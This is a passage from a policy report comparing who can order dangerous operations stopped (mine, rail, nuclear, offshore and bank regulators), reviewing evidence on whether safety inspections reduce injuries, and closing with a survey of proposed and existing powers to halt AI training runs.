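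On offshore oil and gas platforms, Interior Department inspectors act alone, but they work from a checklist that sets out the usual response to each violation. The response may be a warning or an order to shut in one component or the whole platform. (To shut in a well is to close its valves so that it stops producing.) The operator must correct the violation before restarting. It can appeal to a board within the Interior Department, but the order normally stays in force during the appeal.

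MSHA protects the miners at surface coal mines, and a separate 1977 federal law protects neighbors and the land. Under that law, an inspector must order mining to stop, in whole or in part, if it puts the public in imminent danger or is likely to cause significant and imminent environmental harm. In most coal states, a state agency has taken over the routine inspections.

Congress passed both laws in the same year but put more checks on the surface-mining order. The order normally lapses after 30 days unless the agency holds a hearing at or near the mine. The company can also ask the Interior Department for temporary relief, which an operator under an MSHA closure order cannot do, and the department must answer within five days.

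### Closing a railroad line or a fleet

Only the head of the Federal Railroad Administration, its administrator, can order a railroad line closed. An inspector who finds track that may be too dangerous to use can issue a notice describing it. The head of the track division then considers whatever the railroad submits within three days and makes a recommendation to the administrator, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notice of track conditions*. The administrator can skip these steps if the public needs immediate protection, and the order stays in force while the railroad seeks review.

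In its manual, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) tells staff that a cumbersome process is unacceptable in a true emergency, but it also lists the evidence they should collect if they have time: photographs, track charts, two to four weeks of records on hazardous cargo, and any available information on what the order would cost. FRA issued only 22 emergency orders from 1970 through 2000. According to the manual, it used the power sparingly because the railroad gets no hearing beforehand.

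Emergency Order No. 34 shows how differently an agency's leaders and its field officials can see a decision. In 2025, Silverliner IV trains, self-propelled cars from the 1970s that the Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority (SEPTA) runs on commuter lines around Philadelphia, had five fires or dangerous episodes of overheating. In the February fire, about 325 passengers had to climb down beside the tracks. According to FRA's *Emergency Order Establishing Additional Requirements for Ensuring the Safe Operation* (2025), one car overheated in June and again in September, after someone had apparently fitted the wrong replacement part.

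On October 1 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't issue orders, recommended taking all the Silverliner IVs out of service. The same day, FRA's administrator issued an order that let SEPTA keep running them if it met 14 conditions, including inspecting all of the approximately 225 cars within 30 days. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2025) told Pennsylvania's governor that removing the cars would have taken away more than half of SEPTA's commuter fleet. According to the local news site Billy Penn (2025), SEPTA could also have complied by withdrawing the cars but had no plans to.

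At the end of October, FRA gave SEPTA two more weeks for the inspections and until December 5 to install circuits that cut power when a car overheats. It added three conditions and kept its authority to remove the cars, according to the Federal Register's *Emergency Order to Prevent Fire Hazards on Passenger Equipment Operated by SEPTA* (2025).

This may have been the right decision, since many stranded passengers would have driven, which is more dangerous than taking a train. But the order came nearly eight months after the first fire, and a single inspector might have prevented the last one. The fault light on the car that burned was on the day before, and it was still on when SEPTA's mechanics inspected the car overnight. Silverliner IVs legally count as locomotives, so an FRA inspector who had seen the light could probably have taken that car out of service with a special notice.

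Other agencies also do not let field staff issue their broadest stop orders. The acting head of the Federal Aviation Administration issued the order that grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019. At the Food and Drug Administration, a division director, or someone acting for the director, decides whether to put a drug trial on hold.

### Nuclear resident inspectors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has at least two full-time resident inspectors at each operating nuclear power plant. According to *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* (Lochbaum, 2014), the NRC's predecessor began a trial of this arrangement in 1974 that ran until October 1976, and the NRC adopted it in 1977. Until then, inspectors traveled from regional offices and spent only about a quarter of their time at plants.

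The NRC's resident inspectors visit the control room, read the operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and ask employees whether anything worries them. When they find a significant safety problem, they promptly tell the plant's operators and NRC management, according to the NRC. They can't personally order the reactor to shut down.

A resident inspector at the Salem plant in New Jersey, for example, reports to a branch that also oversees the Hope Creek and Susquehanna plants. The chain continues up to a division, a regional administrator and, under the structure described in the NRC's *Office of the Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector*, a national office for reactor inspection. An urgent concern can go up this chain by telephone in a day. A finding that isn't urgent goes into a written report, and the agency may spend months deciding how serious it is.

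The NRC's senior officials can order a nuclear plant to shut down immediately, without a court order or a prior hearing. They rarely need to, because the plant's license already contains most of the rules for when it must shut down. The license's technical specifications list the equipment that must work and how long the plant can run without it. For example, operators commonly have 72 hours to fix a broken emergency diesel generator before they must begin shutting down the reactor.

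A resident who notices that the generator is broken can therefore start the time limit just by pointing it out. The company shuts down its own plant under a rule it accepted years earlier. This is faster than an order from headquarters, but it covers only the failures written into the rules. In 1997, Congress's auditors reported that inspectors thought the shutdown guidance "does not cover all situations," as quoted in *Cumulative Effects of Regulation* by the campaign group EFMR. Some inspectors also said they couldn't easily tell a safe plant from an unsafe one. The NRC has since changed how it rates plants, so the complaint is dated, but an inspector who can't tell whether a plant is safe isn't well placed to order a shutdown.

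The NRC gave another reason for restraint when it argued against posting inspectors permanently in control rooms. It feared that in an emergency, operators might consult the inspector or defer to them on decisions that the company has to make. That is a good argument against letting inspectors direct operators, but a weaker one against letting them only order a stop. Stopping a reactor isn't simple either, though, because the fuel stays hot and needs cooling for a long time afterward.

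In March 1987 the NRC received a tip that operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania were sleeping on duty. The agency's leadership ordered the plant to shut down about a week later, and it stayed closed for two years. Although a week is quick for a national agency, it is a long time to leave a reactor in the charge of operators who sleep on duty.

In the second case, NRC staff suspected in late 2001 that the lid of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse in Ohio was cracked, and they drafted an order to shut the plant by December 31. The company objected, and senior officials let it run until mid-February. In March, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the company money, which the agency's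 chairman disputed. But resident inspectors had seen signs of the leak without understanding them, so they might not have closed the plant any sooner.

In March 2026 the NRC announced changes that it expected to cut routine inspection hours by 38 percent. It kept its resident inspectors but dropped five of their inspection procedures and moved the most important parts into others, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Reactor performance gives the agency some justification, since 90 of the 95 reactors it oversees were in its top category for 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. However, those ratings depend partly on the inspections. In a September 2026 letter, the Senate Appropriations Committee questioned whether the NRC had adequately evaluated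 the combined effect of its many reforms.

### On-site bank examiners

The largest American banks also have government staff on the premises. Examiners from the Federal Reserve or the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, read internal reports, meet managers and test how the bank measures risk. In 2012 the Comptroller's office had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase, but they didn't recognize the danger of trades that lost the bank more than $6 billion.

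A bank examiner who finds a weakness raises it with the lead examiner, and the team usually sends the bank a confidential letter listing "matters requiring attention," with deadlines. If the bank doesn't fix them, the regulator can lower its confidential rating or negotiate an informal agreement. The next step is a formal cease-and-desist order, which is legally binding and needs approval from lawyers and senior officials. A bank that contests the order gets a hearing, which normally starts 30 to 60 days after the charges.

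Bank regulators can issue a temporary cease-and-desist order if waiting could bankrupt the bank or seriously harm its finances or depositors. The order takes effect as soon as the bank receives it, and the bank has ten days to ask a federal court to lift it. An examiner can recommend this order but can't issue it.

Silicon Valley Bank in California had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023, about three times as many as similar banks had. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had spent more than seven months preparing an informal agreement, and the bank failed before they finished it. Customers withdrew $42 billion in one day, and the state closed the bank the next morning.

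The supervisors were plainly too slow, but an examiner with the power to halt the bank's activities might not have saved it. The losses came mainly from bonds it had bought when interest rates were low, so an order would have had to forbid more purchases in 2021, when the bonds still looked safe. By 2023, halting any activity would not have recovered the money, and a public order might itself have started the run.

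### Which officials can stop what

The table sets out the main powers. The three at the bottom belong to an agency's leadership.

| Official | What stops | Trigger | Approval needed | How long | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadside inspector | A truck | A defect or load likely to cause an accident or breakdown | None | Until repaired | The rule sets out no appeal |
| Railroad inspector | A locomotive or car | Unsafe to use; a freight car must also break a standard | None | Until repaired | Immediate reinspection by another inspector |
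| Meat inspector | Some meat, a machine or a line | Contamination, dirt, cruelty, or no way to tell if meat is safe | None | Until the problem is fixed | The inspector's supervisor |
| Coast Guard port commander | A ship | Serious defects in the ship or its crew's abilities | None beyond the commander | Until corrected | Senior Coast Guard officers |
| Offshore inspector | A component or a platform | A serious violation on a checklist | None | Until corrected | An Interior Department board |
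| Surface-mining inspector | All or part of a mine | Imminent danger to the public or environmental harm | None | Until corrected; normally 30 days without a hearing | The Interior Department, with temporary relief possible |
| Railroad administrator | A line, a fleet or a practice | An emergency that could kill or injure people | The administrator's own decision | Until the administrator lifts it | A conference, then a hearing |
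| Senior NRC officials | A reactor | A threat to public health or safety | A senior official's decision | Until the plant meets the order's terms | A hearing, usually afterward |
| Bank regulators' leaders | A banking practice | Likely insolvency or serious harm to the bank or depositors | A senior decision, with lawyers | Until the ordinary case ends | A federal court |

Field officials tend to have the power to stop something when it has clear limits, the defect is visible, written criteria exist, and a mistake is easy to undo. A truck with bad brakes meets all of these conditions, but a bank meets almost none. A bank's problems are spread through its accounts, examiners have to use judgment, and nobody can easily reopen a bank after its customers have fled.

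Railroads are the best evidence for this pattern because one agency uses both levels of authority. An inspector can take one Silverliner IV railcar out of service, but only the administrator can take out 225. The danger in each car may be the same, but removing 225 keeps many more people from getting to work.

Inspectors' power to stop work doesn't always depend on how much a stoppage costs or how easily the hazard can be judged. An inspector acting alone can shut in an offshore platform, even though this can cost a great deal and restarting the wells takes time. A surface-mining inspector can close an expensive operation over environmental harm, which is harder to judge than a worn brake. But a track inspector can only slow trains over a broken rail, even though the break is visible, has an exact location and violates a written standard.

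The number of outsiders who depend on an operation may explain these cases better than its cost. When one oil platform stops, its owner loses money but customers buy oil from someone else, whereas stopping a commuter line, a power plant or a bank deprives many people of a service they can't quickly replace. This would also explain why a mine inspector can close a whole coal mine. But with so few agencies to compare, it would be easy to find some explanation that fits.

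Written criteria may be as much a result of the stop power as a reason for granting it. Trucking companies would presumably complain if Ohio stopped a truck that Indiana had just let through, so agencies whose inspectors can stop trucks have good reason to agree on a list of defects. An agency could write such a list before giving its inspectors the power.

OSHA is the hardest case to reconcile with the pattern. The law requires the Secretary of Labor to ask a judge for an injunction to clear an unsupported trench, although the logic that applies to trucks would let an OSHA inspector clear it alone. The trench has clear edges, anyone can see that its walls have no bracing, and OSHA's rules specify when a trench needs protection. If the inspector stopped the work by mistake, the crew could return within minutes.

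## Does enforcement reduce injuries?

An inspection at an ordinary American workplace probably reduces serious injuries there by 4 to 9 percent over the next few years. The evidence from mines, where inspectors come far more often, is less consistent. None of the main studies separates the effect of the power to stop work on the spot from the effects of the visits, fines and publicity that go with it, so there is no good estimate of how many injuries that power prevents.

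### Why simple comparisons mislead

If OSHA inspects a hundred factories because each has just had a bad accident, those factories will probably still have more injuries the next year than a hundred it didn't inspect, because they were more dangerous to begin with. A researcher could wrongly conclude that inspections cause injuries. Pairing each inspected factory with a similar uninspected one may not solve this. According to the *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), such comparisons can be highly inaccurate because the two groups may differ in ways that nobody recorded.

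Researchers can just as easily make the opposite mistake and judge a useless inspection effective if they compare the same factory before and after it. A factory that has had an unusually bad year will tend to have fewer injuries the next year, whether or not an inspector comes.

Injury records are also incomplete. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) explains that younger workers are less likely to report an injury to their employer, and small employers are less likely to report one to OSHA. A steady undercount does limited harm to a comparison, but an inspection may change what the employer records, which is a bigger concern. An employer cited for poor records may start recording more injuries, while one that wants to avoid another visit may record fewer. Deaths are much harder to hide, but they are too rare at any one workplace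 to show whether a particular inspection helped.

The long-term fall in the death rate among American coal miners is hard to credit to any one law, because it was steady and began decades before 1952, when federal inspectors could first close a mine. The rate has fallen to about 4 percent of its 1900 level, according to *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* (Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, 2015). By around 2012 it was 18 deaths per 100,000 full-time workers, less than half the rate for roofers.

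Some of the decline came from changes in how companies mine. Machines took over work that miners had done by hand under a weakening roof, and much of the industry moved to the surface. Figures in Gmeiner and Gmeiner (2022), *Regulation Enforcement*, imply that underground mines of all kinds had about two and a half times as many accidents per hour worked as surface mines in the mid-2000s. A shift to surface mining would therefore lower the industry's accident rate even if no mine became safer.

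Early studies of the 1969 Coal Act mostly checked whether injury or death rates fell afterward. Kniesner and Leeth (2003), in *Data Mining Mining Data*, object that some of these studies credited the law when an existing decline merely continued, and that others ignored the earlier decline. By that standard, almost any law passed during the twentieth century would look like a success. Kniesner and Leeth accept that the Act may have reduced deaths. But it introduced compulsory fines, more inspections and tougher standards along with the wider closure power, so even a sudden drop in deaths wouldn't show which of these had worked.

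### Inspections chosen by lottery

Researchers can avoid much of the selection problem when a regulator chooses workplaces at random, as Cal/OSHA did for some of its inspections. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 workplaces that Cal/OSHA had picked at random with 409 similar ones that it could have picked but didn't. Injury rates fell by 9.4 percent at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent, according to Blanding (2012), in *OSHA Inspections*.

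Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspections had no discernible effect on sales, credit ratings, employment or wages. This is reassuring, but a study of about 800 workplaces could easily miss a small effect on jobs.

Federal OSHA randomized inspections on a larger scale. From 1999 to 2014, it used injury reports to list the most dangerous workplaces outside construction. If a local office couldn't inspect every workplace on its list, software picked some at random. Johnson and colleagues studied the lists from 2001 to 2010. Arnold Ventures, the charitable foundation that paid for the research, summarized an early version covering 13,251 workplaces in *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*.

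The results depend on how the researchers handle workplaces where inspections didn't follow the lottery. Before any adjustment, the workplaces OSHA picked had 3 percent fewer serious injuries (ones that kept someone off work) than those it didn't pick, during the inspection year and the next three. But OSHA inspected only about 80 percent of the workplaces it picked. Adjusting for this gives a reduction of 4 percent, or 0.8 injuries, at each workplace it inspected.

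By the fourth year after the lottery year, OSHA had used the same program to inspect 28 percent of the workplaces that the lottery had not selected. This made the two groups more alike, so the comparison presumably understates the benefit of inspections. In the published article, Johnson and colleagues estimate that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9 percent.

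The lower figure comes from a method that the researchers committed to in advance, which protects against choosing whichever analysis looks best. It fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, because chance would produce a difference at least that large about 7 percent of the time if inspections did nothing. The higher figure is probably closer to the effect of an inspection, because the lower one ignores late inspections in the comparison group. But correcting for late inspections is difficult, since their effects also come later.

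By either estimate, an inspection appears to be worth more than it costs OSHA. Johnson and colleagues estimate that a serious injury costs workers, employers and everyone else a total of about $54,000 in 2018 dollars. Preventing 0.8 serious injuries would therefore be worth about $43,000, while an inspection cost OSHA roughly $3,400. This comparison leaves out what employers spent on fixing hazards, which could be substantial.

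A lottery is a good way to learn what inspections do but probably a wasteful way to choose workplaces. Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending inspectors where a computer model predicted that inspections would prevent the most injuries. It could have done nearly as well by sending them where the model predicted that the most injuries would occur. An employer might reasonably want to know why such a model picked its workplace, but Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2024) acknowledge in a later summary, *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, that the reason can be hard to see.

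### Just above and just below the line

The same OSHA program also allows a comparison between workplaces just above and just below a cutoff. OSHA put a workplace on the main list if its injury rate was above the cutoff. For the 2006 list, one cutoff was 12 cases per 100 full-time workers, counting injuries that led to time off, lighter duties or a transfer. A factory with a rate of 12.1 isn't much more dangerous than one with 11.9, but OSHA was far more likely to inspect it. If injuries then fell more at factories just above the cutoff than at those just below it, inspections are the likely reason.

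Li and Singleton (2019) used this method in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* and found that inspections reduced injuries. In an earlier version (2017), they estimated the reduction at 1.6 cases per 100 full-time workers, or about 13 percent for a workplace with 12 cases per 100. The effect was clearest in manufacturing and weaker in health services, perhaps because inspectors can identify a missing machine guard more easily than what causes nurses to hurt their backs when lifting patients.

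Johnson and colleagues used the same approach to check their lottery results. Being just above the line raised the chance of an inspection by 31 percentage points, and workplaces there had 6.7 percent fewer serious injuries the following year. If the inspections caused the whole difference, they reduced serious injuries at inspected workplaces by about 22 percent (6.7 divided by 0.31), more than twice the lottery estimate.

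The gap may be smaller than it looks. The 22 percent figure covers one year, while the lottery estimate covers several, and the benefit of an inspection may fade over time. The cut-off method also has a wide margin of error and applies only to workplaces near the cut-off, which may respond differently from the most dangerous ones.

### Does the threat alone help?

Employers may also improve safety because they fear an inspection, even if none comes. Johnson and colleagues looked for this effect among workplaces that OSHA hadn't picked for inspection, comparing those just above the line with those just below it. Those above had faced a much higher risk of a visit, but their later injuries were no lower.

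That result is weaker evidence against deterrence than it seems, because employers can't respond to a threat they don't know about. OSHA didn't tell employers that they were on the list until an inspector arrived. The cutoff changed from year to year and depended on injury rates from two years earlier, so an employer would have had trouble working out whether it was on the list.

Employers seem to respond when they can see the threat. In 2009 OSHA began issuing more press releases about serious violations, which local newspapers and trade journals picked up. OSHA didn't announce the policy, so other employers probably learned of it only by reading about someone else's violations. Johnson (2014), an early study, used a cut-off to separate the effect on the named employer from the effect on others likely to see the news. The final article, *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), found that other workplaces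 improved their compliance and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed about 210 inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did.

This suggests that much of the benefit of enforcement may appear at workplaces that no inspector visited, where a study of inspected workplaces wouldn't find it. The factor of 210 doesn't measure how useful inspectors are compared with press officers, because a press release needs an inspection to report on.

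Inspections also seem to reduce injuries unrelated to the hazards that inspectors cite. Mendeloff and Gray (2005) compared types of injury and found that citing a particular standard reduced the injuries related to it, but that inspections reduced other injuries too. A manager cited for an unguarded press may also start paying attention to the wet floor beside it. A closure order might have the same effect, perhaps a stronger one, but their study covered OSHA, whose inspectors can't issue closure orders.

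In a 2016 systematic review of workplace safety enforcement, Emile Tompa and colleagues found strong evidence that inspections leading to penalties reduce injuries, and much weaker evidence that inspections without penalties do. However, inspectors impose penalties where they find violations, and those workplaces have the most room to improve, so the penalties themselves may not account for the whole difference.

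### Two hundred regressions on coal mines

Kniesner and Leeth used quarterly records for underground coal mines from 1983 to 1997 to study whether enforcement worked better in mining, where inspectors come often and can stop production. The average mine had four to five safety inspections a quarter, and about one inspection in twenty led to a withdrawal order.

Kniesner and Leeth ran more than 200 versions of their analysis and chose the one most favorable to MSHA. In that version, if inspections leading to withdrawal orders became 10 percent more common at the other mines in a district, injuries at a given mine fell by about 1.6 percent. For inspections leading to fines, the figure was 2.5 percent. Most of the other versions showed no significant benefit. With that many attempts, a favorable result is likely to appear by chance, as Kniesner and Leeth acknowledge.

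This is the closest any of the mining studies comes to measuring closure orders separately, but it measures only whether orders at other mines scare an operator into being more careful. It can't show whether an order at the operator's own mine got people out before a roof fell. It also combines imminent-danger orders with those for missed deadlines and repeated negligence, and it counts only orders based on serious violations. It would leave out an order that cleared miners from under a roof that had become dangerous through nobody's fault.

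Kniesner and Leeth also tried to measure whether enforcement at a mine reduced injuries at that same mine. They write that none of these versions of their analysis showed a benefit, and they attribute this to the selection problem, since more injuries at a mine lead to more inspections. However, their appendix lists two versions in which more withdrawal orders at a mine were associated with very slightly fewer injuries there.

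Their data do show how long closures lasted. The table gives the number of days between an inspector issuing an order and lifting it.

| Type of order, underground coal, 1983–1997 | Median | A quarter lasted at least | One in twenty lasted at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imminent danger | 1 day | 8 days | 178 days |
| Missed deadline | 3 days | 25 days | 282 days |
| First order for unwarrantable failure | 1 day | 5 days | 52 days |
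| Later orders for unwarrantable failure | Less than a day | 2 days | 26 days |

An order may cover a single machine, so 178 days doesn't necessarily mean a mine stood idle for half a year. Still, an operator has much more to fear from a closure than from a typical fine, which averaged $184 per citation in 2002 dollars. If operators respond to costs, closures should deter them more than citations do. The estimates don't clearly show this, but they are too imprecise to rule it out.

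Kniesner and Leeth conclude that MSHA was inspecting too much. By their most favorable estimate, it would take about 3,600 extra inspections to prevent one injury. They estimate that those inspections would cost $464,000, counting only the inspectors' wages, and that the benefit would be $219,000. They propose moving a quarter of MSHA's coal enforcement budget, $27.5 million a year, to measures such as heart screening. They calculate that this would save almost 700,000 years of life, at $40 per year saved.

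That last calculation is hard to believe because it implies that each of the roughly 71,000 coal workers in 2000 would gain nearly ten years of life from one year's spending. Even if most of the benefit went to people outside mining, the figure of $40 could hardly hold for hundreds of thousands of patients.

Kniesner and Leeth's estimate of what inspections achieve also has problems. They left out inspections that focused on health, and they counted ventilation as a health matter. But ventilation also keeps methane from building up, as the Upper Big Branch investigation showed. Their method also relies on small changes in a system where inspections are frequent, so it can't show what would happen if inspections stopped.

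### More inspections or higher fines

Gmeiner and Gmeiner studied two changes in 2007 and reached a much more favorable conclusion about mine inspections. In April, MSHA raised its fines sharply. In a published example, the average fine at one Peabody coal mine would have risen from $68 to $586. In October, the agency announced that it would complete every inspection the law required, which it had not been doing. Some local offices then inspected considerably more often, while others changed little.

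The higher fines had no measurable effect on accidents. After the October announcement, accidents began to decline at mines whose local offices had increased their inspections. Gmeiner and Gmeiner estimate that by the end of 2009 the extra inspections had reduced accidents by 42 percent at surface mines and 22 percent underground. Regular inspections had risen by only about 41 percent at surface mines and 11 percent underground.

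These effects are large, but the unadjusted averages differ much less. In the table, "more inspections" means that the local office increased inspections by more than the median.

| Mines | Accidents per quarter, April–December 2007 | Accidents per quarter, 2008–2009 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface, more inspections | 0.348 | 0.318 | −9% |
| Surface, others | 0.235 | 0.220 | −6% |
| Underground, more inspections | 2.729 | 2.492 | −9% |
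| Underground, others | 1.652 | 1.455 | −12% |

In underground mines, accidents fell by a larger percentage where inspections did not increase. Gmeiner and Gmeiner respond that accidents at those mines had already been falling, while at the mines with more inspections the decline began only after the announcement. Their estimates also describe the end of a two-year decline, so they should be larger than the averages. Both points are fair, but the size of the effect then depends heavily on how accidents would have changed if the earlier trends had continued, which makes the 42 percent figure less convincing than the direction of the result.

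The finding on fines also needs some caution, because only about half a year separated the two changes and operators had little time to respond to the fines before inspections increased. Larger fines may also work differently. Li (2022), in *Workplace Safety and Worker Productivity*, found that injuries fell by 20 percent at coal mines after they received a "flagrant" violation, the kind with the largest fines. Some of that drop might have happened anyway, since inspectors use this category for mines with the worst failures, and mines usually recover after a bad period. The miners also produced 6 percent less, and Li values the lost output at 1.3 times the savings from fewer injuries.

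### After a disaster

Mine operators can become much more careful without any extra inspections. Gowrisankaran and colleagues studied underground coal mines from 2000 to 2014. After a disaster, which they defined as an accident with at least five deaths, they followed the other mines in the same state.

In the second year after a disaster, the death rate at those other mines was 80 percent below its average, and the rate of less severe accidents was 18 percent below. Output per hour fell by 11 percent, and census data suggested that the states' mining companies employed more managers. MSHA hadn't increased its scrutiny of these mines.

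The 80 percent figure is uncertain because there were only a handful of disasters and deaths are rare at any one mine. The general pattern of fewer accidents and slower production is believable, since more careful mining should lead to both. The cause is less clear. Managers may have feared prosecution or public anger, or the disaster may have reminded everyone how dangerous the work was. State inspectors may also have become stricter, which wouldn't appear in MSHA's records.

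The results after a single death were different. MSHA inspected the mine more, and minor accidents there fell by 14 percent, but severe accidents and output didn't change significantly. Severe accidents at one mine are so rare, though, that the study could have missed a real improvement.

Gowrisankaran and colleagues also calculate that the extra safety after a disaster cost about two and a half times what it was worth. For every hour worked, mines lost $4.84 of production and gained $1.93 in prevented deaths and injuries, with a life valued at $6.5 million. The benefits would match the costs only if a life were valued at nearly $18 million. This calculation concerns how careful mines should be in general. It has little bearing on imminent dangers such as a cracking roof, where getting miners out is clearly worth the lost production.

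### Telling investors

Publicity seems to matter in mining too. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, mainly a banking law, required mining companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their safety records in their financial reports. These records were already public on MSHA's website. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared the registered companies' mines with other mines. According to the law professor Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, inspectors wrote about 11 percent fewer citations per hour at the registered companies' mines after the change, and injuries fell by 13 percent. Productivity also fell.

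The Upper Big Branch explosion also happened in 2010 and may have frightened large, well-known companies more than small private ones. That would make the disclosure rule look more effective than it was. The large companies may also have recorded a smaller share of their injuries, but that wouldn't explain why inspectors found fewer violations.

An earlier version of the study, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems*, found that a company's value fell by an average of 0.39 percent around the time it disclosed an imminent-danger order. For a company worth $1 billion, that is $3.9 million, far more than the usual fine. But *Setting Materiality Thresholds for ESG Disclosures* found that share prices didn't react to coal companies' periodic safety reports. Both could be right, since investors are more likely to learn something new from a prompt closure notice than from a table in a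 quarterly report. The loss shows how investors respond to news of an order, though, and MSHA could publicize a dangerous mine without having the power to close it.

There is less evidence on the pattern-of-violations rule that MSHA adopted in 2013. *A Victory for American Coal Miners* (Goodwin 2013) reported MSHA's forecast that the rule would prevent a large number of injuries. There doesn't seem to be a published study of whether it did, and one would be hard to carry out because MSHA has issued so few pattern notices.

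### Why the results differ

Many of these studies measure different things. In the OSHA lottery, most workplaces went from no recent comprehensive safety inspection to one. Kniesner and Leeth studied the effect of slightly more enforcement at mines that inspectors already visited every few weeks. Inspectors probably find the obvious hazards on a first visit and fewer hazards on a fifth visit in the same quarter.

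That can't be the whole explanation, because Gmeiner and Gmeiner found a large benefit from a small increase in enforcement at mines that inspectors already visited regularly. The type of enforcement may also matter. Gmeiner and Gmeiner studied complete inspections of a mine by its own local office, while Kniesner and Leeth's preferred analysis used penalties at other mines, which an operator may barely hear about. Some of the disagreement may also come from differences in their statistical methods.

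Most of these studies also count injuries that happen often enough to analyze, such as falls, cuts and strained backs. Closure powers are mainly meant to prevent roof falls, explosions and trench collapses, which may kill nobody for years and then kill 29 people in an afternoon. An agency could be good at preventing common injuries and bad at preventing these disasters, or the reverse.

### The comparison nobody has made

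Comparing the two lottery studies doesn't show whether inspectors' power to close a dangerous area themselves prevents injuries. Inspections reduced injuries by about 9 percent both in California, where inspectors have this power, and under federal OSHA, where they don't. But the studies covered different workplaces and measured injuries differently. Random inspections also rarely turn up an imminent danger, so the averages would look much the same even if the power saved a life each time an inspector used it.

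Comparing quarries with highway cuts wouldn't work either because, even if the rock is identical, quarries also have regular inspections, different safety standards and different fines. If fewer people died in quarries, we couldn't tell which difference was responsible.

A fair test would change only inspectors' power to stop work. A state that runs its own safety program, and whose inspectors now have to go to court to stop work, could give half of its district offices, chosen by lottery, the power to close dangerous areas. The other offices would get the power after two or three years. Every office would keep the same number of inspections, the same fines and the same policy on press releases. Researchers could then compare injuries between the two groups of districts, both at workplaces that inspectors visited and at those they didn't, since the new power might make other employers more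 careful too.

A cheaper but less reliable test is possible in mining, where some inspectors are presumably quicker than others to issue closure orders. If MSHA assigned inspectors to mines roughly at random, researchers could compare injuries at the mines of quick and slow inspectors who issued similar numbers of citations. MSHA's public data don't include inspectors' names, as Gmeiner and Gmeiner note, so the agency would have to supply a code for each inspector.

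Even a well-designed trial might not find a difference in injuries. Judging by the GAO's survey of OSHA inspectors, perhaps 30 employers a year failed to correct an imminent danger when asked. If one in ten of those dangers killed someone whom an immediate order would have saved, the power to issue such orders would save three lives a year nationwide, plus any it saved by making employers more careful. Several thousand American workers die on the job each year, and the total routinely changes by far more than three from one year to the next.

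Measuring how long people stay in danger would be more practical. Inspectors in both groups of offices could record when they recognized an imminent danger, when the last worker left the area, and whether anyone went back in before it was safe. They would also need to record which stops turned out to be unnecessary and what each of those cost.

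## Who can stop AI development today

Nobody could run such an experiment on AI developers yet, because no federal law in the United States gives an official a dedicated power to stop a training run. As of December 2026, the company's own managers normally make that decision. Some companies have begun to bring in outside evaluators, and members of Congress have proposed letting a cabinet secretary order a stop. The European Commission can already take a model off the market in the European Union, which is different from stopping its training.

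| Arrangement | Who can order a stop | How fast | On what finding | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Only the company | Whenever its managers or board decide | Whatever persuades them | Voluntary, and just beginning |
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | Immediately, if there is no time for notice | A present or impending risk of catastrophe | A House bill, under revision |
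| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | Only after an incident | One of the incidents on the bill's list | A House bill |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | No set time | That restricting the model is necessary and appropriate | In force |

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, called for outside organizations to place evaluators inside frontier developers. On September 18 more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations responded with a public letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). In November OpenAI reached its first agreements, with four assessors.

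The signatories want embedded evaluators to have the same access as the company's own senior risk staff. Evaluators could use the relevant systems, data, tools and offices and talk privately with employees, though companies could withhold sensitive customer data. Evaluators with this much access would be harder to mislead than the inspectors at Upper Big Branch, because they would work in the building every day and a guard's warning that they had arrived would be of little use.

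If an evaluator becomes seriously worried about a training run, the signatories want the company to allow prompt, unfiltered contact with its board. They also want evaluators to be free to publish their findings, after a time-limited process for removing sensitive details. The board can tell managers to stop the run, and the prospect of bad publicity may persuade managers to stop it. But the evaluator can't stop it, and none of the letter's five conditions would change that. OpenAI's four assessors can't halt anything either. The conditions also don't require anyone to warn a government agency.

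Companies can agree to less than the signatories want. Evaluators need the company's consent for access, so a developer that dislikes a report could decline to renew the arrangement. The signatories therefore ask for protection from retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Nuclear resident inspectors and bank examiners can't order a stop themselves, but they work for agencies that can, and the plant or bank can't remove them.

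### How a warning would reach the Secretary of Commerce

A bipartisan bill from July 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require the largest developers to accept outside evaluation. It covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed verifier, a private organization independent of the AI industry. The verifier could see unredacted materials and records at any time, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. (Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is one of the bill's sponsors.)

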